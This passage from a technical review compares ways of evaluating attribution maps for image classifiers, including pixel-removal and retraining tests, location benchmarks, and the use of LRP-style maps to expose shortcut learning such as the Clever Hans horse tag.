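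*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, but only 0.5% when the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it.

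The size of this effect depends on the pattern of removed pixels, which differs between maps. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used random removal orders to show that isolating pixels from their neighbors contributes to the drop. A speckled map may therefore score well when the most relevant pixels are removed first, because removing them breaks up edges all over the image. Removing whole patches reduces this advantage.

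Filling the holes from their surroundings doesn't solve the problem completely. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) did this with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Integrated gradients lowered the output by far the fastest at first, so a test that stopped early would have ranked it first, but its curve then flattened. The review attributes this pattern to adversarial examples and reports that LRP and occlusion weren't affected by them.

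### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They replaced the highest-scoring pixels in both the training and test images with the average color, then trained new networks from scratch. If accuracy drops sharply, the removed pixels must have contained information that the remaining pixels lack.

Researchers showed the benefit of retraining with an artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 inputs carried information about the answer. They deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the 12 useless inputs, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed the same until they began removing the informative inputs.

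The main experiment involved training five ResNet-50 networks for every method and every share of removed pixels, on ImageNet and two other datasets. The gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than removing pixels in a random order. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of noisy copies of an image, did much better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad measures how much the scores vary. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map. The experiment didn't include LRP.

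But retraining changes what the test measures. Suppose the original network recognised dogs by the lawn, and a map correctly highlights the lawn. After the tester removes the lawn from every image, a new network can learn to recognise the dogs themselves, so accuracy stays high and the correct map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network isn't the one that produced the map, and that accuracy may not fall until every input in a redundant set is removed. They argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed inputs were informative to the original network. That evidence isn't conclusive, because the new network may use information that the original one didn't use.

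*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* notes that the positions of the missing pixels give the new network an additional cue. If a map highlights exactly the pixels that show a dog, removing them leaves a gray silhouette of the dog, which the network can learn to recognise.

ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps slightly beat the paper's own method on CIFAR-10. When the researchers smoothed their own maps, their method's results became similar to those of the other two. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, but it may make existing information easier to see. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that this bias towards blurry maps also affects ROAD, which was intended to correct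 ROAR.

### Replacements that reveal less

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* introduces ROAD, short for "remove and debias". ROAD estimates each missing pixel from its neighbors and adds a little noise, so that the shape of the removed area is harder to recognise. For example, a missing pixel between two pixels with values of 0.2 and 0.6 might become roughly 0.4 instead of a conspicuous gray or black. ROAD also avoids retraining the network, which takes a lot of computation.

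The replacement pixels shouldn't restore what was removed, though. If software fills in a missing ear so well that the network recognises it again, the test hasn't removed the ear. Keeping the image realistic therefore partly conflicts with removing the information completely.

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured how much these choices matter. They removed random patches and recorded how much of the original class's probability remained on average. The type of replacement had the largest effect, followed by the number of patches, the network and the shape of the patches. A diffusion model, which generates new image content to fit the surroundings, preserved the most probability. Patches from a random training image preserved little because they didn't match the rest of the photo, even though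 each patch looked natural.

Training also affected how networks reacted to patches of average color, even between two ResNet-50 networks. The one trained on heavily altered images still recognized objects with much of the image missing. A vision transformer can avoid replacements by leaving out the tokens of the removed patches. Its output then behaved much as it did with the diffusion model.

### Combining both orders

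Blücher and colleagues combined five replacements, four patch sizes and two networks into 40 versions of the test. They used these to rank LRP, several gradient methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet images. Removing the most relevant patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. Even the best method changed:

| Order | Patches from another image | Diffusion model |
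|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | Integrated gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, integrated gradients |
| Least relevant first | LRP, gradient, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, gradient |

A researcher who wants a particular method to win can therefore often find a version of the test in which it does.

The disagreement partly comes from how much room each test leaves for improvement over random removal. Suppose the class probability averages 0.2 over the steps of a random removal. A perfect map can lower this average by at most 0.2 when the most relevant patches are removed first, but could raise it by up to 0.8 when the least relevant are removed first. Removing the most relevant patches first then hardly distinguishes good maps from mediocre ones. With a realistic replacement and a random average of 0.8, removing the least relevant patches first has this problem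 instead.

Their solution, symmetric relevance gain, takes the area under the curve when the least relevant pixels are removed first and subtracts the area when the most relevant are removed first. The result for a random order cancels out. For the four patches worth 6, 3, 1 and 0, the areas are 7 and 3, so the gain is 4. Samek and colleagues had already described this area between the curves in the appendix of their 2015 paper, but few researchers adopted it.

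With the symmetric measure, the 40 versions produced only seven rankings, which differed mainly among the weaker methods. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 when the two removal orders were scored separately. The symmetric measure solves much of the problem of choosing a replacement, but consistent rankings can still share a bias. In the example with the dog's head, the centre map would achieve 80% of the best possible gain on this measure too.

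Blücher and colleagues then compared more methods on a standard ResNet-50. They divided each image into 25 patches and filled in missing patches from their surroundings. Like the test, three of the methods remove patches: Shapley values, PredDiff and ArchAttribute. Shapley values average the effect of adding a patch over many combinations of the other patches. PredDiff measures the effect of removing a patch from the complete image, and ArchAttribute measures the effect of adding it to an empty one.

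| Method | Symmetric relevance gain |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same replacement as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, average color | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| PredDiff | 0.33 |
| Gradient, averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 |
| Gradient | 0.25 |
| ArchAttribute | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 |

LRP ranks first among the methods that don't remove patches, and it needs only one backward pass. Gradient times input, which gives the same map as LRP-0 in a ReLU network, scores hardly better than a random order. The choice of rules therefore matters more than whether a method belongs to the LRP family. Taking absolute values raises the score of gradient times input from 0.05 to 0.19, so much of its poor result comes from how the test treats signs.

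Shapley values have an advantage because they measure nearly the same thing as the test. Using the same replacement for the Shapley values and the test adds another 0.07. Blücher and Vielhaben work at the same institutions as LRP's developers, and the comparison used only 100 images, so an independent repetition on a larger set would be useful.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Most recent comparisons that rank an LRP variant first also come from people who were proposing one, such as Lee and Millan Arias (2025) and Gibaru and Nyiri (2026). In the VGG-16 results for DynamicLRP, the best method again depended on the order of removal. SmoothGrad led when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but not on the combined measure.

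The study of satellite and aerial images mentioned earlier (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) did not propose a method of its own. It examined LRP, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered images. Klotz, Burgert and Demir used three image collections and ten measures of quality, including faithfulness, and questioned whether methods and measures developed for everyday photos suit such images. A field or forest can fill a satellite image, so removing half of it may leave the network with plenty of evidence for the class. The curve would then be flat because the scene is repetitive, whether the map is good or bad.

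Neither Blücher and colleagues nor Lee and Millan Arias tested RAP or AGF. Their results support well-chosen LRP rules over simple gradient methods, but they don't show whether RAP and AGF would still outperform LRP in a test that combined both orders.

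## Testing a map against known locations

Location tests leave the image unchanged, so they avoid the gray holes and colored squares of removal tests. But they assume relevance should lie inside the box or outline people have drawn around the object.

### Five measures on ten pixels

Suppose an image has ten pixels, and the first four show a dog. A map gives the dog's pixels scores of 20, 2, 2 and 2, and each of the six background pixels a score of 1. Pixel accuracy and mask overlap need a threshold that turns the map into an outline. The table uses the average score, 3.2, as the threshold, and only the first pixel exceeds it.

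| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside-inside ratio | Average score outside the object divided by the average inside | 1/6.5 = 0.15 |
| Pixel accuracy | Share of pixels that the thresholded map labels correctly | 7 of 10 = 70% |
| Mask overlap | Pixels in both the thresholded map and the outline, divided by pixels in either | 1 of 4 = 25% |
| Average precision | Share of dog pixels among those ranked so far, averaged over the ranks where a dog pixel appears | 100% |
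| Pointing game | Whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object | Hit |

A lower outside-inside ratio is better, and a map with equal scores everywhere gets 1. Average precision is perfect here because all four dog pixels rank above the background. If a background pixel came second, the shares would be 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, and the average would fall to 80%.

When objects are small, a poor map can still have high pixel accuracy. A map that marks nothing would get 60% in this example. Its mask overlap would be 0% for the dog, although papers often average this figure with the overlap for the background. The pointing game uses only one of the ten pixels, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* notes that pointing to the centre of the image already scores well.

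### RAP's signed ratio

Nam and colleagues extended the outside-inside ratio to negative relevance. They wanted positive relevance on the object and negative relevance on the background, so their formula divides misplaced relevance by well-placed relevance:

$$\mu = \frac{\bar{R}^+_{\text{out}} + \bar{R}^-_{\text{in}}}{\bar{R}^+_{\text{in}} + \bar{R}^-_{\text{out}}}$$

Each term is an average per pixel, inside or outside the object's box. According to the paper, more negative relevance outside the box lowers $\mu$. This is true only if the formula uses the absolute value of negative relevance, which isn't shown in the formula.

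For example, suppose the positive averages are 4 inside and 2 outside, and the negative averages are −1 inside and −2 outside. Then $\mu$ is 0.5 whether we use absolute sizes (3/6) or keep the minus signs (1/2). Changing the negative average outside to −3 should improve the score. With absolute sizes, $\mu$ falls to 3/7, or 0.43, but with the minus signs it rises to 1.

The published results suggest that the researchers used absolute values. Gradient times input scatters positive and negative scores over much the same places, so its ratio should be close to 1 if they used absolute values and close to −1 if they kept the minus signs. The paper reports 0.989.

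| Method | VGG-16, all relevance | VGG-16, positive only | ResNet-50, all relevance | ResNet-50, positive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 0.252 | 0.341 | 0.164 | 0.166 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.616 | 0.524 | 0.302 | 0.299 |
| Z-plus | no negative scores | 0.474 | no negative scores | 0.429 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.069 | 0.427 | 1.035 | 0.296 |
| Gradient times input | 0.989 | 0.691 | 0.996 | 0.689 |
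| Integrated gradients | 1.230 | 0.827 | 1.195 | 0.698 |

The columns for all relevance favour RAP because they rely on RAP's definition of a negative score. If part of the object is evidence against the class, a signed LRP map may correctly show that part in blue, but this is scored as an error in the ratio.

RAP also leads when only positive relevance counts, but its uniform shift helps it there. Subtracting 0.9 from every score in the ten-pixel example lowers the ratio from 0.15 to 0.02 without changing the pixels' order. Guided backpropagation comes second in both positive-only columns even though its maps hardly depend on the network's last layer, so a good ratio is no evidence that a map explains the chosen class.

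### Segmentation results for RAP and AGF

Nam and colleagues also compared VGG-16 maps with the object outlines for ImageNet and PASCAL VOC 2012. All figures are percentages.

| Method | ImageNet, pixel accuracy | ImageNet, mask overlap | PASCAL VOC, pixel accuracy | PASCAL VOC, mask overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 79.23 | 62.23 | 73.91 | 55.60 |
| PatternAttribution | 76.84 | 58.05 | not tested | not tested |
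| Z-plus | 75.40 | 55.78 | 70.86 | 49.82 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$ | 72.95 | 50.86 | 69.43 | 46.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.98 | 49.87 | 66.92 | 43.63 |
| Gradient times input | 66.38 | 44.01 | 50.01 | 31.69 |

PatternAttribution is a method related to LRP that learns the root points of deep Taylor decomposition from data. RAP's overlap of 62.23% on ImageNet is close to that of systems trained specifically to find objects. Nam and colleagues list 58.69% for DeepMask, 62.12% for DeepSaliency and 64.22% for the best of these systems.

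Gur and colleagues used the same two sets of outlines to compare AGF with RAP and other methods. On ImageNet, they explained the top class predicted by a VGG-19. On PASCAL VOC, they trained a classifier that can detect several classes in one image and explained each class it detected.

| Method | ImageNet, pixel accuracy | ImageNet, average precision | PASCAL VOC, pixel accuracy | PASCAL VOC, average precision |
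|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGF | 79.9 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 45.9 |
| RAP | 78.8 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 39.6 |

AGF's lead in pixel accuracy grows from 1.1 points on ImageNet to 4.7 on PASCAL VOC, and its lead in average precision from 3.0 to 6.3. One would expect this from a class-specific method, because PASCAL VOC photos often show several classes and RAP's map stays much the same for all of them.

### The threshold problem

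Both papers chose the threshold according to the scores a method produces. For methods that produce negative scores, the researchers counted every pixel above zero as part of the object. For methods that produce only positive scores, they counted every pixel above the map's average.

With the average as the threshold, the ten-pixel map has a pixel accuracy of 70%, because one very high score pulls the average above the dog's other three pixels. If a method subtracts 1.5 from every score, the map counts as signed, so the threshold becomes zero and the accuracy rises to 100%. RAP and AGF subtract a uniform amount in most layers, but z-plus doesn't. Part of their lead over z-plus may therefore come from where they place zero rather than from a better ranking of the pixels.

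Nam and colleagues report that their results were stable with other thresholds, including the median and various percentiles, but they give no figures. Stability across percentiles is reassuring because a percentile threshold marks the same number of pixels in every map. Average precision needs no threshold if it uses the full ranking of pixels. However, Gur and colleagues describe setting thresholds for the segmentation test in general, and if they did so before computing average precision, all the pixels below the threshold would be tied.

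The papers also group methods inconsistently. Gur and colleagues count integrated gradients among the methods with only positive scores, while Nam and colleagues include its negative scores in their ratio. The comparison between RAP and AGF avoids these problems because both methods had a threshold of zero.

### When the network uses the background

The main objection to location tests is that a network may not rely on the object. If it recognises dogs by the lawn around them, a faithful map scores badly on all five measures, while the output of an unrelated object detector scores well. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* cites classifiers that miss a cow on a beach but report a "herd of sheep" in a lush, hilly landscape with no sheep.

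A correct map can also score low on mask overlap even when the network uses the object. If the network recognises a dog by its muzzle, and the muzzle covers a tenth of the dog's area in the image, a map that marks only the muzzle has an overlap of 10%.

RAP's near-tie with DeepSaliency therefore shows that RAP is good at finding objects, but doesn't show that VGG-16 relied on them. The objection is weaker for AGF, which aims to mark the pixels that the network identifies as belonging to the class. It still applies, though, because an outline drawn by a person can't show which pixels those are.

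Checking where a map places relevance is a fair test if researchers know where the relevance has to be. They can ensure this by controlling the network's connections or by designing the task.

### Grids of four images

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) builds on an existing test called the Grid Pointing Game. Four images of different classes are placed in a two-by-two grid, and an attribution map is computed for the class of one of them. The score is the share of positive relevance that falls in that image's cell. For example, if the cells contain 6, 2, 1 and 1 units of positive relevance and the image is in the first cell, the score is 0.6.

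Each cell contains a whole photograph, so a map can highlight the lawn around the dog without lowering its score. The test penalises class-insensitive methods. If a method gives the same map for all four classes, its four scores add up to 1 and average 0.25, the same as for a uniform map.

However, the network still processes the whole grid. Rao and colleagues used only images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, yet one of their grids contains two kinds of dog, and the features of one raise the logit of the other. A map that assigns relevance to the other dog's cell may therefore be correct, even though the test counts that cell as wrong.

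Their DiFull test removes this possibility by passing each image through the convolutional layers separately and giving each cell its own classifier, so the other three images can't affect the explained logit. Any relevance outside that logit's cell is therefore an error. Two opposite cells contain images of the same class, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling that class. Separating the images is a stronger control than painting over the other three, because a painted patch can still influence the network through its shape and position.

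Grad-CAM failed this test at the last convolutional layer, where it is usually applied. It averages gradients over all positions before weighting the feature maps, so it also highlighted the second image of the class, which had no influence on the logit. The gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients scored almost perfectly, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero.

DiFull is only a minimum requirement, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, because it doesn't test where the relevance falls within the right cell. A map that spreads relevance evenly over that cell would pass.

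In the ordinary grid test, the same gradient methods did poorly at the input pixels. At the last convolutional layer, gradient times input and integrated gradients found the right cell about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from explaining only the top of the network, which is an easier task.

### LRP on the grids

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) added LRP, which the 2022 study didn't include, and extended the tests to seven networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The main LRP composite used the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ in the dense layers, z-plus in the convolutions and the bounded-input rule at the pixels. This composite was the only backward-pass method that reliably found the right cell at the pixel level, and it did about equally well at every depth.

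The result depends strongly on the rule for the convolutions. Rao and colleagues replaced z-plus with the gamma rule and tried $\gamma$ values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25. Values up to 0.01 gave poor results, especially at the pixels, while 0.1 and 0.25 worked well.

One proposed explanation is that rules favouring positive contributions preserve the signs of the relevance scores at the last convolutional layer. In a grid of two images, for example, that layer might have a relevance of 5 in the dog's cell and −3 in the cat's cell when the class being explained is "dog".

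| Rule below the last layer | Scores in the dog's cell | Scores in the cat's cell | Share of positive relevance on the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-plus | 5 in total, none negative | −3 in total, none positive | 100% |
| LRP-0 | 45 and −40 | 40 and −43 | 45/85 = 53% |

Both rules conserve the totals of 5 and −3. LRP-0 adds large positive and negative scores, but the test counts only the positive ones, so LRP-0's test result is close to the 50% that a map with equal scores everywhere would get.

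A good grid score for z-plus therefore mostly reflects the last convolutional layer, where the composite has already separated the images. It doesn't show that z-plus correctly distributes relevance within the grid cell containing the dog, and the rule ignores negative contributions as it propagates relevance back to the input. This agrees with the randomisation tests by Sixt and colleagues, in which composites changed the strength of whole regions but not the detail within them.

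The example also suggests a simple fix for the gradient methods. Averaging the LRP-0 scores within each cell cancels most of the noise and leaves a positive average for the dog and a negative one for the cat. Rao and colleagues did something similar by blurring the finished maps. On VGG-19, integrated gradients with a blur window of 257 pixels beat Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though integrated gradients explained the whole network. For VGG-19, the gradient maps evidently contained information about the right cell, but noise hid it.

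Blurring didn't help gradient times input on networks with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues confirmed this by adding batch normalisation to VGG-19. They suggest that centring activations around zero makes the signs of the contributions nearly random and moves information about their direction into the biases, which gradient times input ignores.

LRP was also nearly perfect on DiFull, but Rao and colleagues warn that the z-plus rule can fail this test. Because z-plus lacks implementation invariance, someone could rebuild the network to compute the same function in a way that makes the rule assign relevance to disconnected pixels.

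Neither study tested RAP or AGF. RAP would probably do badly on the grid, because its maps hardly change with the class.

### Questions about simple shapes

CLEVR-XAI uses a controlled task rather than a controlled network. Its 10,000 computer-generated images each show three to ten objects on a plain gray surface, and the network answers questions about them, such as what shape the large red object is. The generator records which objects each question concerns and which pixels they occupy. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions with one target object each and 100,000 complex questions that can involve several, for example in a comparison or a count.

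This design avoids two weaknesses of photographs. The background contains no information about the answer, and the objects are in random positions, so a map that marks the image centre has no special advantage. The question also selects the object, so a method that highlights every object that stands out will mark many wrong objects.

The benchmark's own two measures are relevance mass accuracy, the share of relevance that falls on the target objects, and relevance rank accuracy, the share of the highest-ranked pixels that lie on them. Neither requires the map to fill the whole object. A map that puts all its relevance on one corner of a target cube has a mass accuracy of 100%.

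The developers compared ten methods on a relation network, which answers questions by comparing pairs of image positions. The good results for z-plus seemed to contradict the finding that its maps hardly depend on a network's upper layers, because the network needs the question to identify the relevant object.

The benchmark still assumes that the network uses only the object that the task makes relevant. A trained network might also use other objects, for example to judge whether an object is large. DiFull doesn't need this assumption, because the tester has cut the connections.

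### The attempt to reproduce it

Sixt and Landgraf trained a relation network on the same task. It answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.3% for the original. For each of 1,000 cases, they then made three z-plus maps, one for the correct answer, one for a wrong answer of the same type, and one for a different question about the same image.

Changing the question moved the relevance to other objects, but changing the answer made no visible difference, so the map for "cube" looked like the map for "sphere". The researchers scaled all maps to run from 0 to 1 and found that changing the question shifted about ten times as many pixels by nearly the full range as changing the answer did.

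The architecture explains why both results can be true. The network divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid of positions and forms all 4,096 pairs of them. It attaches a numerical representation of the question to each pair before further layers process it. The question therefore changes the activations of those layers, which z-plus uses to divide relevance. The answer affects only the starting point of the propagation, and z-plus loses that influence as it passes relevance back through the layers.

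How serious this is depends on the map's purpose. The same object provides the evidence for "sphere" and against "cube", so a good map for either answer should highlight that object. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* makes the related argument that similar maps for different classes are unsurprising in ordinary classifiers, because these process the image in largely the same way for every class until the last layer.

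That argument can justify highlighting the same object for both answers, but not giving nearly identical scores. The curved edge of a sphere should count for "sphere" and against "cube", but z-plus doesn't show this difference. Sixt and Landgraf add that retraining only the final layers for a new task would not change the maps. Z-plus can therefore show which object the network used, but not why it gave one answer rather than another. The location test can't detect this failure because both answers concern the same object.

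### A system with known equations

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used a task that has no images. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of fluid heated from below that is a standard example of chaos. Its state consists of three numbers that change according to three equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

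The network receives the current state and predicts the state 0.25 time units later. Here the location of the relevance is one of the three inputs. Since the equations are known, the researchers could calculate without the network how strongly each future value depends on each current one.

They calculated a separate reference for each family of methods. The reference for the raw gradient is the true derivative. For LRP and gradient times input, it is the current value times that derivative. The two references can differ greatly. Near $x = y = 0$, a tiny push determines which way the system goes, so the derivatives with respect to $x$ and $y$ are large, but multiplying them by values near zero gives small scores.

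Higgs and colleagues tested three versions of LRP at 500 states. One used the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in every layer. The other two replaced it in the second-to-last layer, one with the gamma rule and the other with the z-plus rule. The epsilon and gamma versions had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, compared with 0.68 for the z-plus version. The z-plus version also matched the physical reference less well than the other two, although it differed from them in only one layer.

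In forecasting, the physics often involves opposing influences, such as heating and cooling. A rule that discards negative contributions can't show how they balance.

The ranking of the rules is less informative than it looks, because the reference for LRP is gradient times input, which LRP-0 reproduces in a ReLU network apart from the biases. The epsilon rule was therefore likely to do well and z-plus likely to do worse, whether or not gradient times input correctly defines a contribution.

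The references also describe the physical system rather than the network. The network explained 99.99% of the variation in the test data, but a network can forecast well without learning the correct derivatives. Higgs and colleagues found that the scores often departed most from the references in the stable regions, where the forecasts were most accurate. They conclude that because errors grow slowly there, many incorrect derivatives still produce good forecasts. In those regions, a faithful map of the network would differ from the references, so a poor match may be due to what the network learned rather than to the attribution method.

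## Using maps to find what a network relies on

A developer debugging a network doesn't know in advance where the relevance should fall. A map can suggest what the network relies on, but the developer then has to check the suggestion. The best-known example is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined two classifiers trained on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image's small patches in one long list of numbers. Both had state-of-the-art accuracy on classes such as "horse".

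### A horse and a source tag

LRP maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, which LRP can also explain, most of the relevance was on a tag in the lower left corner naming the photo's source. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class. The test photos came from the same collection, so relying on the tag did not hurt test accuracy. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its master.

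Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse photos. The Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

The neural network acts as a control for the first edit. Removing pixels can lower a score just because the image looks strange, but this edit barely affected the network. The second edit is stronger evidence because it shows that the tag can produce the answer "horse" without a horse in the image. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later found the same shortcut in PASCAL VOC with a method that also shows how certain the relevance is.

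Maps can also show what a network ignores. In a network trained to play a pinball video game, relevance became concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and disappeared from the flippers. Recorded games showed that this was because the network moved the ball next to a switch and then nudged the table so that the ball rolled over the switch again and again.

### Clustering the maps

Finding a shortcut by eye requires someone to look at the right photos. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, groups similar maps so that a person only has to inspect a few from each group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the steps:

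1. Compute a map $h_i$ for every image of a class, and shrink the maps if necessary.
2. Measure how similar each pair of maps is, for example with $s_{ij} = \exp(-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Keep only the similarities between near neighbours.
3. Put the similarities in a matrix $S$ and their row sums in a diagonal matrix $D$, and compute the smallest eigenvalues of $I - D^{-1}S$ and their eigenvectors.
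4. Use the eigenvectors as coordinates for the maps and cluster them.

For example, four maps might form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. If each map has a similarity of 1 to itself, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.19, 0.95 and 0.95. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. The second eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the pairs.

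SpRAy found four clusters among the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse photos. One contained maps of horses and riders, and another maps of hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two contained maps of the source tag, one for portrait photos and one for landscape photos. The tag probably formed two clusters because its position differs between the formats. A tag whose position varied from photo to photo would be harder to find by comparing maps pixel by pixel.

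SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photos at the edges. In aeroplane photos, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

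### What the network saw

If a map highlights a bird's head, the network may have used the color of the eye, its shape or something else in the same place. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, try to separate these possibilities. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) works like LRP, but at a chosen layer it passes on relevance only from selected channels:

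$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, \delta_j R_j$$

Here $\delta_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to a selected channel and 0 otherwise. Suppose A and B are separate channels in the example layer from earlier sections. Unit 1 scores 3 in the map for A and −3 in the map for B. These contributions cancel in the ordinary LRP-0 map, where unit 1 scores 0.

A map for one channel doesn't show what the channel detects. CRP therefore comes with relevance maximisation, which finds the images in a collection where the channel was most relevant to a class and crops them to the relevant parts. The usual approach selects images by activation, but a channel can be highly active without affecting the answer much.

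For a photo of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary map mostly highlighted the head. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) showed that the most relevant channel was one for the dotted texture on the bird's body. People name such channels by interpreting example images, and one channel doesn't always correspond to one concept.

Achtibat and colleagues also compared four channels that responded to buttons and keys. All four were active on similar parts of the same photos, but their relevance differed. Two channels for round buttons counted for "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard keys did the opposite.

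In another example, the map for a photo of a safe highlighted a watermark across the middle. The researchers set the 20 channels most relevant there to zero, one after another. The network's confidence changed, but the watermark was not decisive, because the network could also recognise the safe by other features. The researchers could distinguish this case from the horse tag only by setting channels to zero, because the two maps looked much alike.

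One of these channels was also relevant for "whistle", "mop", "screw" and several other classes whose photos had similar watermarks. But the network used the same channel to detect a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Deleting the channel could therefore make the network worse at recognising pumas and spider webs.

### Do maps help people?

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people could use the explanations to detect a shortcut. They trained one VGG-16 to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it. Participants recruited online saw explanations for images with the border and judged whether the border had affected the network's answer. Each explanation method had its own group of 25 people. Guessing would give 50% in both columns.

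| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Ordinary LRP and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) did worse than Grad-CAM but better than integrated gradients. With Grad-CAM, participants blamed the border in nearly half of the cases where the network had ignored it. A conventional map can therefore easily lead people to suspect a shortcut that the network doesn't use.

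People were also poor judges of how much the explanations helped them. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, but did barely better than chance. Participants rated integrated gradients and LRP clearest and CRP least clear. This is a reason to give little weight to studies that ask people which map they prefer, such as the one for RELAX.

The CRP group saw example images as well as maps, so the study doesn't show which of the two helped. Achtibat and colleagues were also testing their own method, and they told participants which artifact to look for. Finding an unknown shortcut is harder, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test it.

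### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

A shortcut in a self-supervised network can affect every classifier built on its features. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* used BiLRP, which explains the similarity of two images, to look for such shortcuts.

The medical example used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to radiology images and their captions. The researchers trained a classifier on its features to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two collections. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. On images from the smaller and more varied collection, accuracy was only 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who did not have it. BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-19 images to text printed on the X-rays.

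The 40% is just 10 of 25 images. All the COVID-19 images came from the smaller collection, while most of the others came from the larger one. A classifier trained on this mixture could learn to recognise which collection an image came from, even with sound features, so the example doesn't prove that PubMedCLIP caused the errors.

The experiments on ImageNet provide better evidence because they include a supervised network with the same ResNet-50 architecture. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the photos. CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins (a method similar to SimCLR) all matched photos of people with fish by the people instead of the fish. The researchers then trained linear classifiers for 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish, and tested the classifiers on truck photos that all had the logo added and fish photos that all contained people. The table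 gives accuracy in percent.

| Features | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP, corrected | 85.2 | 85.0 | not tested | not tested |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

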